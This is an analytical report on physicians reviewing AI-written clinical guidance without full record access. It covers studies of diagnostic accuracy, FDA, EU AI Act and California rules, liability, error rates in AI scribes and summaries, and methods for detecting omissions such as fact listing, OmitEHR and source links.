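NeuronFeed's *AI dialogue system boosts emergency room diagnostic accuracy by 25%* reports that residents' accuracy on the hard cases rose from 58.9% to 73.4% with the AI. That is a gain of 14.5 percentage points, or 25% relative to their accuracy without it. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time, so the result is encouraging but not firm.

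The significance of the gain depends on what information the physicians had in the unassisted sessions, which NeuronFeed does not describe. If they had only the complaint, the study shows that questioning a model about the record is better than having no access to the record, as one would expect. If they had the full record, the residents did better by questioning the model than by reading the record themselves, which would be a strong argument for level 2.

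NeuronFeed also reports that the senior physicians asked targeted questions to test particular diagnoses, while the residents asked broader, exploratory ones. This matters for omissions because a broad question, such as whether there is anything else of note, again lets the model choose which facts to include.

In these designs the model has nearly all the evidence. In *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) instead divided the evidence about synthetic patients between two models. GPT-4o-mini played the physician and received the patient's demographic details and a few initial symptoms. DeepSeek-Chat, acting as the AI collaborator, received other symptoms but not the demographic details. In each round the simulated physician named two candidate diagnoses, and the AI replied with a message and its own list of candidates.

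The researchers wanted to limit two faults in the AI's list. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when the physician already has the right diagnosis among the candidates and the AI's list omits it. A *complementarity error* occurs when the physician's final candidates lack the right diagnosis and the AI's list lacks it too. For each fault, an algorithm keeps a threshold τ that controls how readily a diagnosis gets onto the list, and updates it after every case:

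new τ = max(0, τ + η(E − ε))

E is 1 if the fault occurred and 0 if not, ε is the fault rate the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a fault raises the threshold by 0.095, which makes the next lists longer, and each case without a fault lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen faultless cases cancel one fault, so the rate settles at no more than about one in 20. Noorani and colleagues proved that the long-run fault rate stays within the target however the human behaves. The method needs the true diagnosis after each case, which a hospital may learn weeks later or never.

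In the simulation, the physician abandoned correct diagnoses more often as the researchers tolerated more counterfactual harm. The researchers then tested 50 people on a task outside medicine. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed how many shapes of a certain kind it held by naming three consecutive numbers. They then saw an AI's list, glanced at the image again, and revised their guess.

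In one version of the system, participants whose first guess included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's lists included it and in 35.3% when a list omitted it. In another version, participants whose first guess was wrong ended up right in 35.8% of trials when the AI supplied the right number and in 6.4% when it did not. Part of each gap may arise because images that mislead the AI are also hard for people, but the results suggest that leaving an answer off a list can lead people to abandon it, even though the list contains no argument against it. These participants had at least glimpsed the source, whereas a physician at level 1 has not and so has even less reason to keep a diagnosis that the guidance omits.

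### Guidance after the physician's own answer

Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, divided cases between a model and a person, an approach that learning to guide rejects, but added guidance to the cases the model hands over. Their model reads reports of lower-back MRI scans and judges whether the spinal canal or a nerve opening is narrowed at a given level. It decides the clear cases itself, and for each uncertain one it gives a person its main reason for the diagnosis, its main reason against, a conclusion and a probability.

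Twenty biomedical researchers without special knowledge of the spine tried this on 30 of the cases about which the model was least certain. The test did not include the physicians who would use the system. Participants first answered each case without guidance. If their answer matched the model's, they moved on to the next case. If it differed, they saw the guidance and could change their answer or keep it.

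All 20 became more accurate with the guidance, and on average they also did better than the model alone. They were more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong, so they weren't just deferring to it. This is better evidence of human judgement than any of the simulations provide.

But the participants had worked on the case before they read the guidance, which a physician at level 1 cannot do. The design also makes it hard to tell what helped. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants knew when guidance appeared that the model had chosen the other answer, and a second look at the case might have been enough to improve the score. Including a group who were told only that the model's answer differed, without reasons, would have settled this. When a participant and the model made the same mistake, no guidance appeared and the mistake went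 uncorrected.

One example from the study shows how a physician can check guidance without the record. The model put the probability of foraminal stenosis at 60%. Its reason against the diagnosis was that the term never appeared in the report, and its reason in favour was that the report described a narrowed nerve opening at that level, with pressure on the nerve. Foraminal stenosis means such a narrowing, and the guidance included this finding, so a physician who saw only the guidance could have corrected the probability.

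### Judges who cannot see the text

Reading-comprehension experiments have tested deliberately wrong advice on people who cannot see the source. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked human judges questions about a long passage that the judges had not read. A single human adviser, who had read the passage, argued for one answer and could show short quotations, but argued for a wrong answer half the time. The judges were right 74% of the time, compared with the 50% they would have scored by always believing the adviser. When two human advisers argued for opposing answers, accuracy rose to 84%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and human judges reached 88%, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. Guidance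 with quotations from two opposed models might therefore be safer than a single summary. In the case of the breathless patient, a model assigned to argue for a blood clot would probably quote the swollen calf. In a clinic, however, someone must first think of the clot, whereas a reading test always includes the right answer among the options.

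## What the law requires the physician to be able to see

Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and California all expect a professional to check what medical AI produces, but none of the rules discussed here expressly requires the physician to open the patient's record. American federal law comes closest, because it exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device only if professionals can review the basis of its recommendations.

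### The American test for unregulated software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this section. The guidance is not binding, and developers may take another approach if it satisfies the statute. To be exempt, software must meet all four criteria:

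1. Its purpose must not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG. A model that reads a radiologist's report can meet this criterion, but one that reads the X-ray can't. MEDGELLAN could therefore pass, while SLOG and CONFGUIDE would fail.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information. This includes symptoms, test results, discharge summaries and written radiology reports, as well as general sources such as clinical guidelines.
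3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked. Software fails if it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or if it advises patients directly.
4. It must enable the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations". The developer must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient.

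Software that fails the test is a medical device, and its developer may need FDA clearance or approval before selling it. A hospital could therefore lawfully use a guidance-only system that the FDA had cleared for that purpose.

### What counts as reviewing the basis

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients. They should identify the information it uses and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. The FDA also recommends that the output give the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data, but it does not list the full record.

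One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests treatments for kidney failure. It satisfies the fourth criterion because it shows how the patient's data match the criteria in a practice guideline and whether any expected information was missing from the record.

Another example fails, and it is more like guidance-only review. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. The decision is not urgent, and the developer trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still classes the software as a device, partly because the professional cannot tell what information it used or which variables influenced the recommendations. The developer also gives too little detail about its data for the professional to judge whether the results apply to other patients.

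The FDA also considers that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias. In one of its examples, software analyses a radiologist's report on the head scan of a suspected stroke patient and advises whether to start a drug. The FDA classes this software as a device even though it reads only text.

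In the transcript of the FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), agency official Aneesh Deoras said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Deoras also confirmed that software built on a large language model may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables professionals to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA may request usability tests when this is in doubt, but it has no specific recommendations on which tests would be convincing.

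### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It replaced a 2022 version that had drawn complaints from industry and politicians. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the FDA had imposed conditions without a basis in the statute. The four statutory criteria did not change, because only Congress can change them.

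The most important change for AI-written guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third criterion, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may name one diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are highly improbable. It may also summarize a radiologist's findings and add a diagnostic recommendation, which a professional should review, revise and finalize.

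The same leniency can apply to a single risk score, but the software must still meet the fourth criterion, so a probability shown without any findings should not qualify.

The FDA also moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. It clarified that occasional measurements, such as vital signs taken at a visit, generally do not count as a "pattern" under the first criterion, which helps software that reads triage notes meet that criterion. It now advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making further detail available. A short summary with a link to the source fits that advice.

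### Applying the test to the four levels of access

The guidance contains no example of a language model that summarizes a record for a physician who cannot open it, so the table below is analysis, not a regulator's ruling. It assumes that the software meets the first three criteria, the decision is not urgent, and the developer has described the inputs and validation as the FDA recommends.

| Level | Fourth criterion | Main reason |
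|---|---|---|
| 1. Guidance only | Likely to fail | The physician sees only the facts that the model selected |
| 2. Guidance plus questions | Uncertain, with failure more likely | The model also writes the answers, though exact quotations from the record would help |
| 3. Guidance with part of the source beside it | Likely to pass | The physician can compare each recommendation with the evidence for it |
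| 4. Guidance with the full record open | Likely to pass | The physician can check the evidence and look for omissions |

A developer could defend a level 1 system by pointing out that the FDA never mentions opening the record. If the text lists every input, relevant finding and gap, the physician may have enough to form an independent judgement. This argument is reasonable for a narrow decision with a fixed set of inputs, as in the kidney example, but weak for open-ended diagnosis from a long record, because nobody can specify in advance which facts will matter.

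Level 3 can pass the legal test and still hide an omission such as the swollen calf, because the fourth criterion covers only the basis for the software's recommendation.

Urgency can make software a device at any of the four levels. A breathless patient who may have a clot in the lung needs a quick decision, so software intended for such patients would probably be a device even if the physician had the full record open.

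A summary without any recommendation is harder to classify. The FDA says patient summaries can meet the third criterion, but the fourth is about reviewing recommendations, and a developer might argue that a plain summary makes none. Yet a plain summary that leaves out the swollen calf could do as much harm as one that also suggests pneumonia. The developer's argument probably would not work for MEDGELLAN, because its text grades possible problems by likelihood, which is close to what the FDA calls a prioritized list of diagnostic options.

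The fourth criterion also depends on what the developer intends the software to enable. A tool that offers the full record does not become a device just because physicians ignore the record. A hospital that buys exempt software therefore still has to find out whether its own physicians look at the evidence.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Medical software is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Under current device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment.

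The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the Act's rules on human oversight. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
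- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or identify measures for the hospital to carry out.

The Act's wording on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which includes AI-written guidance. But the provider only has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, so a warning on the screen and a short course might be enough. At level 1, the physician has nothing to compare with the guidance, so neither awareness of the bias nor the power to override the guidance helps much.

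The duty concerning anomalies offers a better argument against level 1, because a regulator could conclude that a physician who cannot detect omissions cannot oversee the system effectively. This too is an interpretation, since Article 14 does not mention access to source material. The Act has no equivalent for diagnosis of its rule on remote biometric identification, which requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

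*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a more demanding approach, in which an institution would have to state each claim it relies on, supply evidence for it, and narrow the permitted use where the evidence falls short. Evidence that guidance helps physicians recognize pneumonia would not then entitle a hospital to use it to rule out clots.

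Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start by a year, to 2 August 2028. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of high-risk uses that includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

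Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital that installs a system in 2027 and does not change its design might never have to meet Article 14.

The rules may change again before 2028. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, so that requirements such as those in Article 14 can be limited. The Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025. According to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard, it would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements, although the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later. Parliament and the member states' governments kept this change out of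 the AI amendments in May 2026, the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports. But it is still part of a pending revision of medical device law, on which Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

### California's exception for reviewed messages

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030), in force since January 2025, a clinic, hospital or physician's office that uses generative AI to write a message to a patient about their health must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. Administrative messages, such as appointment reminders, are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

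This exception is reasonable because it encourages clinics to have someone check drafts, and because a disclaimer could mislead patients about a message that a physician has carefully corrected. But the law does not define review. It sets no minimum time and does not require the provider to open the record or note what they checked.

Suppose a draft tells a patient that their potassium is normal and that they should keep taking the same tablets, but the laboratory result in the record is dangerously high. A nurse practitioner reads the draft, finds it clear and sensible, and sends it without comparing it with the test result. The clinic could still plausibly claim the exception. The patient would then be less protected than if nobody had reviewed the message, because there would be no disclaimer to give them a reason to ask.

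The exception therefore guarantees at most that a licensed person has read and considered the text, and reviewers often miss errors in such drafts. A clinic that wants the review to protect patients has to set its own standard, such as checking every test result and dose against the record before sending the text.

### Who is liable for a faulty text

In an American malpractice case, the main question is whether the physician acted as a reasonably competent physician would have in the same circumstances. A physician who signs a discharge summary adopts its contents. Signing a text with a mistake in it is not automatically negligent, but "the AI wrote it" is a poor defence if a competent colleague would have checked the dose of blood thinner against the record.

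In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline American physicians, issued a policy stating that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Under the policy, physicians should be able to give a rationale for following a recommendation, and following one without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The policy does not bind courts or individual boards, but it would still pose a problem for a physician at level 1, whose rationale can rest only on facts that the model supplied.

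If the physician could not open the record, the hospital may bear more of the blame. Hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, and a patient could also argue that the hospital was negligent in designing a workflow that hid the evidence. The physician could still be liable, because a court might find that a competent physician would have refused to decide without the record.

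Developers can argue that they intended a professional to check the output. The fourth FDA criterion strengthens this argument, because exempt software must let the professional rely on their own judgement. They must still be truthful about how well the software works. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a company whose AI summarized patients' conditions for hospital staff. The attorney general alleged that the company's advertised rate of severe hallucinations, less than one in 100,000, was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing. Because the case concerned marketing, it did not decide how a physician, a hospital and a developer would share the damages if a patient were injured.

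European patients will have a more direct claim against developers. Under a 2024 directive on product liability, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026, manufacturers are liable for harm from defective software, including AI. The patient must show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after that date. National law still governs claims against the physician who signed.

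## Finding the errors in model-written guidance

A physician who signs a text is responsible for all its errors, but at level 1 can catch only those visible in the text itself.

### Which errors show without the record

AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, make errors of both kinds. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had three commercial scribes write notes on the same 142 consultations and compared the notes with the transcripts. The examples below come from that study.

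| Type of error | Example | Noticeable without the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction within the text | The note gives the patient a thumb splint, which conflicts with the note's own plan | Yes |
| Medical implausibility | A body temperature of 13.7°C | Yes |
| Plausible false statement | An aspirin allergy in a patient with chest pain, whose answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording | No |
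| Omission | The clinician told the patient to stay off work, and the plan leaves this out | Mostly no |
| Hardened uncertainty | The clinician offered a choice of two antibiotics, and the note lists both as prescriptions | Rarely |
| Slanted emphasis | The clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to call urgently, and the note attaches it to routine follow-up | Rarely |

The invented allergy is especially dangerous because a careful physician would act on it. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, and an allergy is a good reason to withhold it. Another note listed one 500 mg tablet of paracetamol instead of two. One tablet is also an ordinary dose, so the error is easy to miss.

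Readers can spot some omissions. One of the scribes often left out the diagnosis that the clinician had given the patient. In one case it recorded the advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis, and a reader who expects a diagnosis in every note will notice the gap. A template with fixed fields for allergies, current drugs and working diagnosis can therefore make some hidden omissions visible, but not the omission of a fact that has no field, such as the swollen calf.

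*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) explains why omissions are hard to notice even for the clinician who saw the patient. The clinician can catch a false statement by recognizing that something on the page is wrong, but catching an omission requires recalling the visit, perhaps after seeing several other patients. A physician in guidance-only review was not at the visit, so they cannot catch omissions this way.

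When a note makes a statement sound too certain or gives it the wrong emphasis, the error is hard to see because the facts involved are real. The clinician did mention weight gain and both antibiotics, and only the certainty or emphasis has changed. Occasionally the error is easier to notice. One note recorded an ECG as done when the patient still had to arrange it, and a reader might wonder where the result was.

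Spotting an error can also depend on what the reader knows about the visit. Two of the scribes wrote physical examination findings into notes on telephone consultations. A physician who knows that the patient was on the telephone can reject those findings at once, so guidance should state how each consultation took place.

### How often the errors occur

Much of the evidence on summaries of patient records comes from models that are now old. In August and September 2024, ten physicians in San Diego commented on 147 of Epic's summaries, which were generated by a March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kahl and colleagues found 46 mentions of missing information in the comments and 5 of false statements. The physicians commented on whatever they noticed, so these counts are not error rates. The imbalance may also be exaggerated, because a physician can easily wish that a summary had included more but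 has to look up a plausible false statement to discover that it is false.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco counted errors more systematically. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed narratives of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. The researchers analysed the model's narratives in July 2024 and found an average of 2.91 errors in each, compared with 1.82 in the physicians' narratives. On average, the errors were about equally harmful in both. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' could have caused permanent harm.

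Another UCSF study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, by Lin and colleagues, examined 100 summaries written by GPT-4. Of these, 47% had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. Some of the hallucinations were serious. One summary gave a positive result for the HINTS examination, a bedside test that helps distinguish a stroke from an inner-ear problem in dizzy patients, when the result was negative. But in 15 cases the model had filled in words redacted from the research data, and a hospital's own notes would not have those gaps.

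Models do better on some tasks. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, 21 emergency physicians rated very brief summaries of 99 patients' histories on a five-point scale, giving the model's summaries 4.18 for accuracy and the physicians' 3.40. These ratings are overall impressions rather than error counts, and a brief summary has less room for mistakes than a discharge narrative.

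In one of the larger tests of AI scribes in routine care, 31 physicians at UC Davis used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of their own. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues) reports omissions in 18% of the rated notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3%, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan.

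The raters had been in the room, usually a few hours earlier, so they knew things no outside reviewer could. But they had volunteered for the pilot, most rated fewer notes than the researchers had requested, and they worked from memory. If the scribe left out a fact and the physician had forgotten it, the omission would not appear in these figures.

The census by Fox and colleagues is more recent and covers notes from June and August 2026. The scribes worked from recorded and invented consultations, without access to a patient record. A language model searched every note twelve times, each time for a different kind of problem, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived came from 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. Excluding invented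 identities and dates, which a linked patient record might have prevented, the figure is 24.8%.

A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Only 26 of the 618 findings came from the search for notes that contradict themselves. Other searches also found errors visible in the text, such as the impossible temperature, but the share of such errors may well be lower than the 40% in the earlier worked example.

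### Why the rates disagree

Biro's team found errors in 31 of 44 scribe notes (70%), more than twice the share in the census. The two studies covered different scribes and consultations, but a difference in how strictly reviewers judged errors could produce such a gap on its own. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of strictness by having models review the same 1,295 possible errors, from 115 notes, under different instructions.

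| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if at all defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if at all defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | Refute if at all defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

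None of these is the true rate. The two clinicians who checked the census also accepted all 13 sampled errors that the models had rated important but rejected, so their standard seems closer to the lenient one.

Error rates also depend on what reviewers count as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a company's study in which the share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers counted reasonable clinical inference as supported. Reviewers have to decide whether a fact counts as omitted if it appears in the wrong part of the note. In 10 of 40 sampled cases, the census models rejected an omission because the fact appeared elsewhere, although a hurried physician might never read that passage.

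An error rate can also look small because of its denominator. One evaluation of 450 notes found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences. The notes had about 29 sentences each, so if hallucinations were scattered at random, about a third of the notes would contain at least one. The omission figures from Taylor's team and the census are close when both are expressed as the share of notes with an omission, at 18% and 15.4%.

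Human-written notes also do badly under a strict standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one material way, and the notes averaged 7 discrepancies in one collection and 11 in the other. To know whether model-written guidance is worse than what it replaces, a hospital has to judge both by the same standard, because a vendor's error rate alone doesn't provide that comparison.

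### When the record already contains AI text

Once a physician signs a note with an invented allergy, the allergy becomes part of the record that the next model summarizes. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested how such errors spread, using records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of language models. One model rewrote a passage in each record and added a diagnosis that the record did not mention, worded as an open possibility. A second model then summarized each hospital stay from both this version and one with the same rewritten passage but no added diagnosis.

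The added diagnosis reached the summary in 24.6% of cases when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main disease and in 16.1% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. Among five other models that wrote summaries, the rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always kept the hedge, so the summaries still presented the diagnosis as a possibility. Standard quality scores did not reveal the problem.

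A clinician on the team examined 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those appeared in the summaries, and the clinician expected five of these to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The AI text was artificial and the models were openly available for hospitals to run themselves, so the rates may differ for the systems that hospitals buy.

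Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes until they made up half the record. Final summaries of these records were rated 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than summaries of records with the same amount of boilerplate or copied human text. This modest drop was about half the normal variation between runs. Human notes reworded by a model did not have this effect, so the cause is the content of the AI summaries, not their style. Epic's tool does not store its summaries in the chart, so they cannot affect later summaries in this way.

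If a summary repeats an unsupported diagnosis from the record, neither a physician nor software can find the error by comparing the two, because they match. If AI-written passages were labeled, readers would at least know which statements to confirm with the patient or a test result.

### Why a second model misses omissions

A hospital can have another model, known as a *model judge*, check each text before a physician sees it. This works fairly well for catching false statements. Fox and colleagues cite an AI checker with access to the patient's record that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital-course summaries.

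Fox and colleagues compared false statements with omissions by building pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. They corrected each note against a list of facts from the transcript, then removed one fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202. They measured *paired discrimination*, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note the lower score. Ties count as half, and random guessing would score 0.50.

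Across eight designs, the judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 on false statements and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Even these results overstate the judges' practical value, because a clinic has no perfect copy of the note for comparison. When the judges had only a single note, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones.

The judge can check a false statement by looking it up in the source. If the note has "moderate" stenosis, for example, the judge can search the source for the stenosis and find "severe". An omission leaves nothing in the note to look up, so the judge would have to go through the source fact by fact and look for each one in the note. Asking "is anything missing?" does not reliably make it do so. The researchers tried telling the judge to look for omissions, asking it eight times, and letting software rewrite the instructions, but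 none of this gave them a usable detector.

These judges had to answer without extended reasoning. When the researchers allowed it, one judge's score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge from another model family flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of complete ones. Better judges therefore reduce the problem, but they still found false statements much more easily than omissions. People may not have the same weakness. In an experiment that the researchers cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most errors of both kinds.

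### Listing the facts first

Omissions become easier to find when the software turns one open question into many closed ones. Fox and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported items, and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
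4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The researchers first averaged the results into a coverage score, but one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. At a false alarm rate of 2.1% for both methods, this score detected 7.6% of notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6%.

They also tested a single prompt that tells a model to list the facts and check them, and allows it to reason. The two methods compared as follows on the full set of test notes.

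| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its importance and a quotation | A score |

If 180 of 1,000 notes have an omission, as in the UC Davis pilot, then at these rates the single prompt would flag 66 of them and miss 114. It would also wrongly flag 51 complete notes. The separate steps would flag 44 of the notes with omissions and miss 136, and would wrongly flag 22 complete notes.

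The more expensive method may still be better when physicians review only the guidance. A physician who can't open the record can do little with a low score except refuse to decide. A flag that names the missing fact and quotes the source provides the information that the guidance left out.

Both methods failed on facts that were missing from their proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. The thresholds also failed on real scribe notes. Among 261 notes from the census, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of those with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which the census had found no error. Some of these apparent false alarms are probably real omissions that the strict census did not count. With a new threshold, the two rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would have to set the threshold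 using its own notes, separately for each product.

### OmitEHR

Listing every fact gets expensive when the source is a whole hospital stay. OmitEHR, which Lin and colleagues developed at Stanford, reduces the work by learning what clinicians consider worth mentioning. It checks the hospital-course section of a discharge summary in two steps:

1. **Salience.** A small model scores each sentence in the record by the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary. It learned this from past admissions and the summaries that clinicians wrote for them.
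2. **Coverage.** A language model takes the K sentences with the highest scores and checks each against the AI-written summary. It gives 0 if the content is absent, 1 if the summary reflects it indirectly, and 2 if the summary states it.

The possible omissions are the sentences that are important but absent:

O = TopK(S; salience) ∩ {s ∈ S : coverage(s) = 0}

Here S is the set of sentences in the record, and the researchers set K at 100. Because the language model checks at most K sentences, its cost does not grow with the length of the record. A check took 18 to 20 seconds and cost $0.03 to $0.13, about a sixth as much as having a language model score every sentence.

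Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without knowing which came from OmitEHR and which from a version that used a language model for both steps. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from the other version. Both clinicians confirmed only 2.84 and 0.68 of these, respectively, which suggests that physicians differ widely about what a summary must include. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both considered clinically meaningful.

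Neither clinician accepted 109 of the 250 possible omissions that OmitEHR flagged, which is more than four false alarms per summary. Nobody read the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences, so the number of omissions it missed is unknown. In a separate test, the 100 top-ranked sentences included only about half of those whose content had appeared in the clinician's own summary. Records repeat information, so the top 100 may have covered a larger share of the distinct facts. OmitEHR also reflects the habits of past clinicians, so it would probably flag a swollen calf if they usually mentioned such findings, but not if they usually left them out.

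### Links from each statement to its source

A source link lets the physician compare a statement with its source, as a model judge does when checking for false statements. If the cardiologist wrote "severe" stenosis and the summary has "moderate", the physician can click the link and see the original word. Links also help the physician spot uncertain findings that the summary presents as certain, because the hedge is visible in the original wording. They work best if the software leaves unsupported statements unlinked. Software that always links to the most similar line, like the click-to-inspect design described earlier, can make an invented statement appear to have a source.

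Clinicians still have to open a link to check each statement. If each check takes ten seconds, a summary with 29 statements takes almost five minutes, about as long as they now spend on the whole chart. In practice they will check only a few statements, probably the ones that look odd. They are therefore likely to miss a plausible false statement, such as the invented "worsening control" of diabetes in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. It would make sense for a model judge to choose which links they should open.

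An omission leaves no statement in the summary to attach a link to, so the software would have to start from the record and mark important sentences that have no counterpart in the summary, as OmitEHR does. The click-to-inspect study did not measure whether links help readers catch errors. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the whole source beside the text, which gives readers more than links do, found about half of the omissions.

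## Measuring whether physicians correct faulty drafts

An automatic check or a source link prevents harm only if the clinician then corrects the text. Software can easily count corrections by comparing the draft with the signed version. Measuring the share of errors that clinicians catch also requires counting the errors they left in, which is easiest when researchers have planted the errors themselves.

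### Planted errors in replies to patients

Many American patients write to their physicians through an online portal, and more than 100 health systems have a model that can draft the reply. In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* on whether primary care physicians notice errors in these drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI-generated draft that the physician could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained an error.

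Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. The right-hand column below adds what a physician would need in order to notice each one.

| Error in the draft | What a physician needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt medication name | Familiarity with drug names |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | The current advice |
| No recognition that the symptoms could mean a blood clot and were urgent | The patient's description of the symptoms |
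| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The description of the child's symptoms |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that happens when the body lacks insulin. It often causes vomiting and stomach pain, so people can mistake it for an infection, but a child who has it needs hospital treatment at once.

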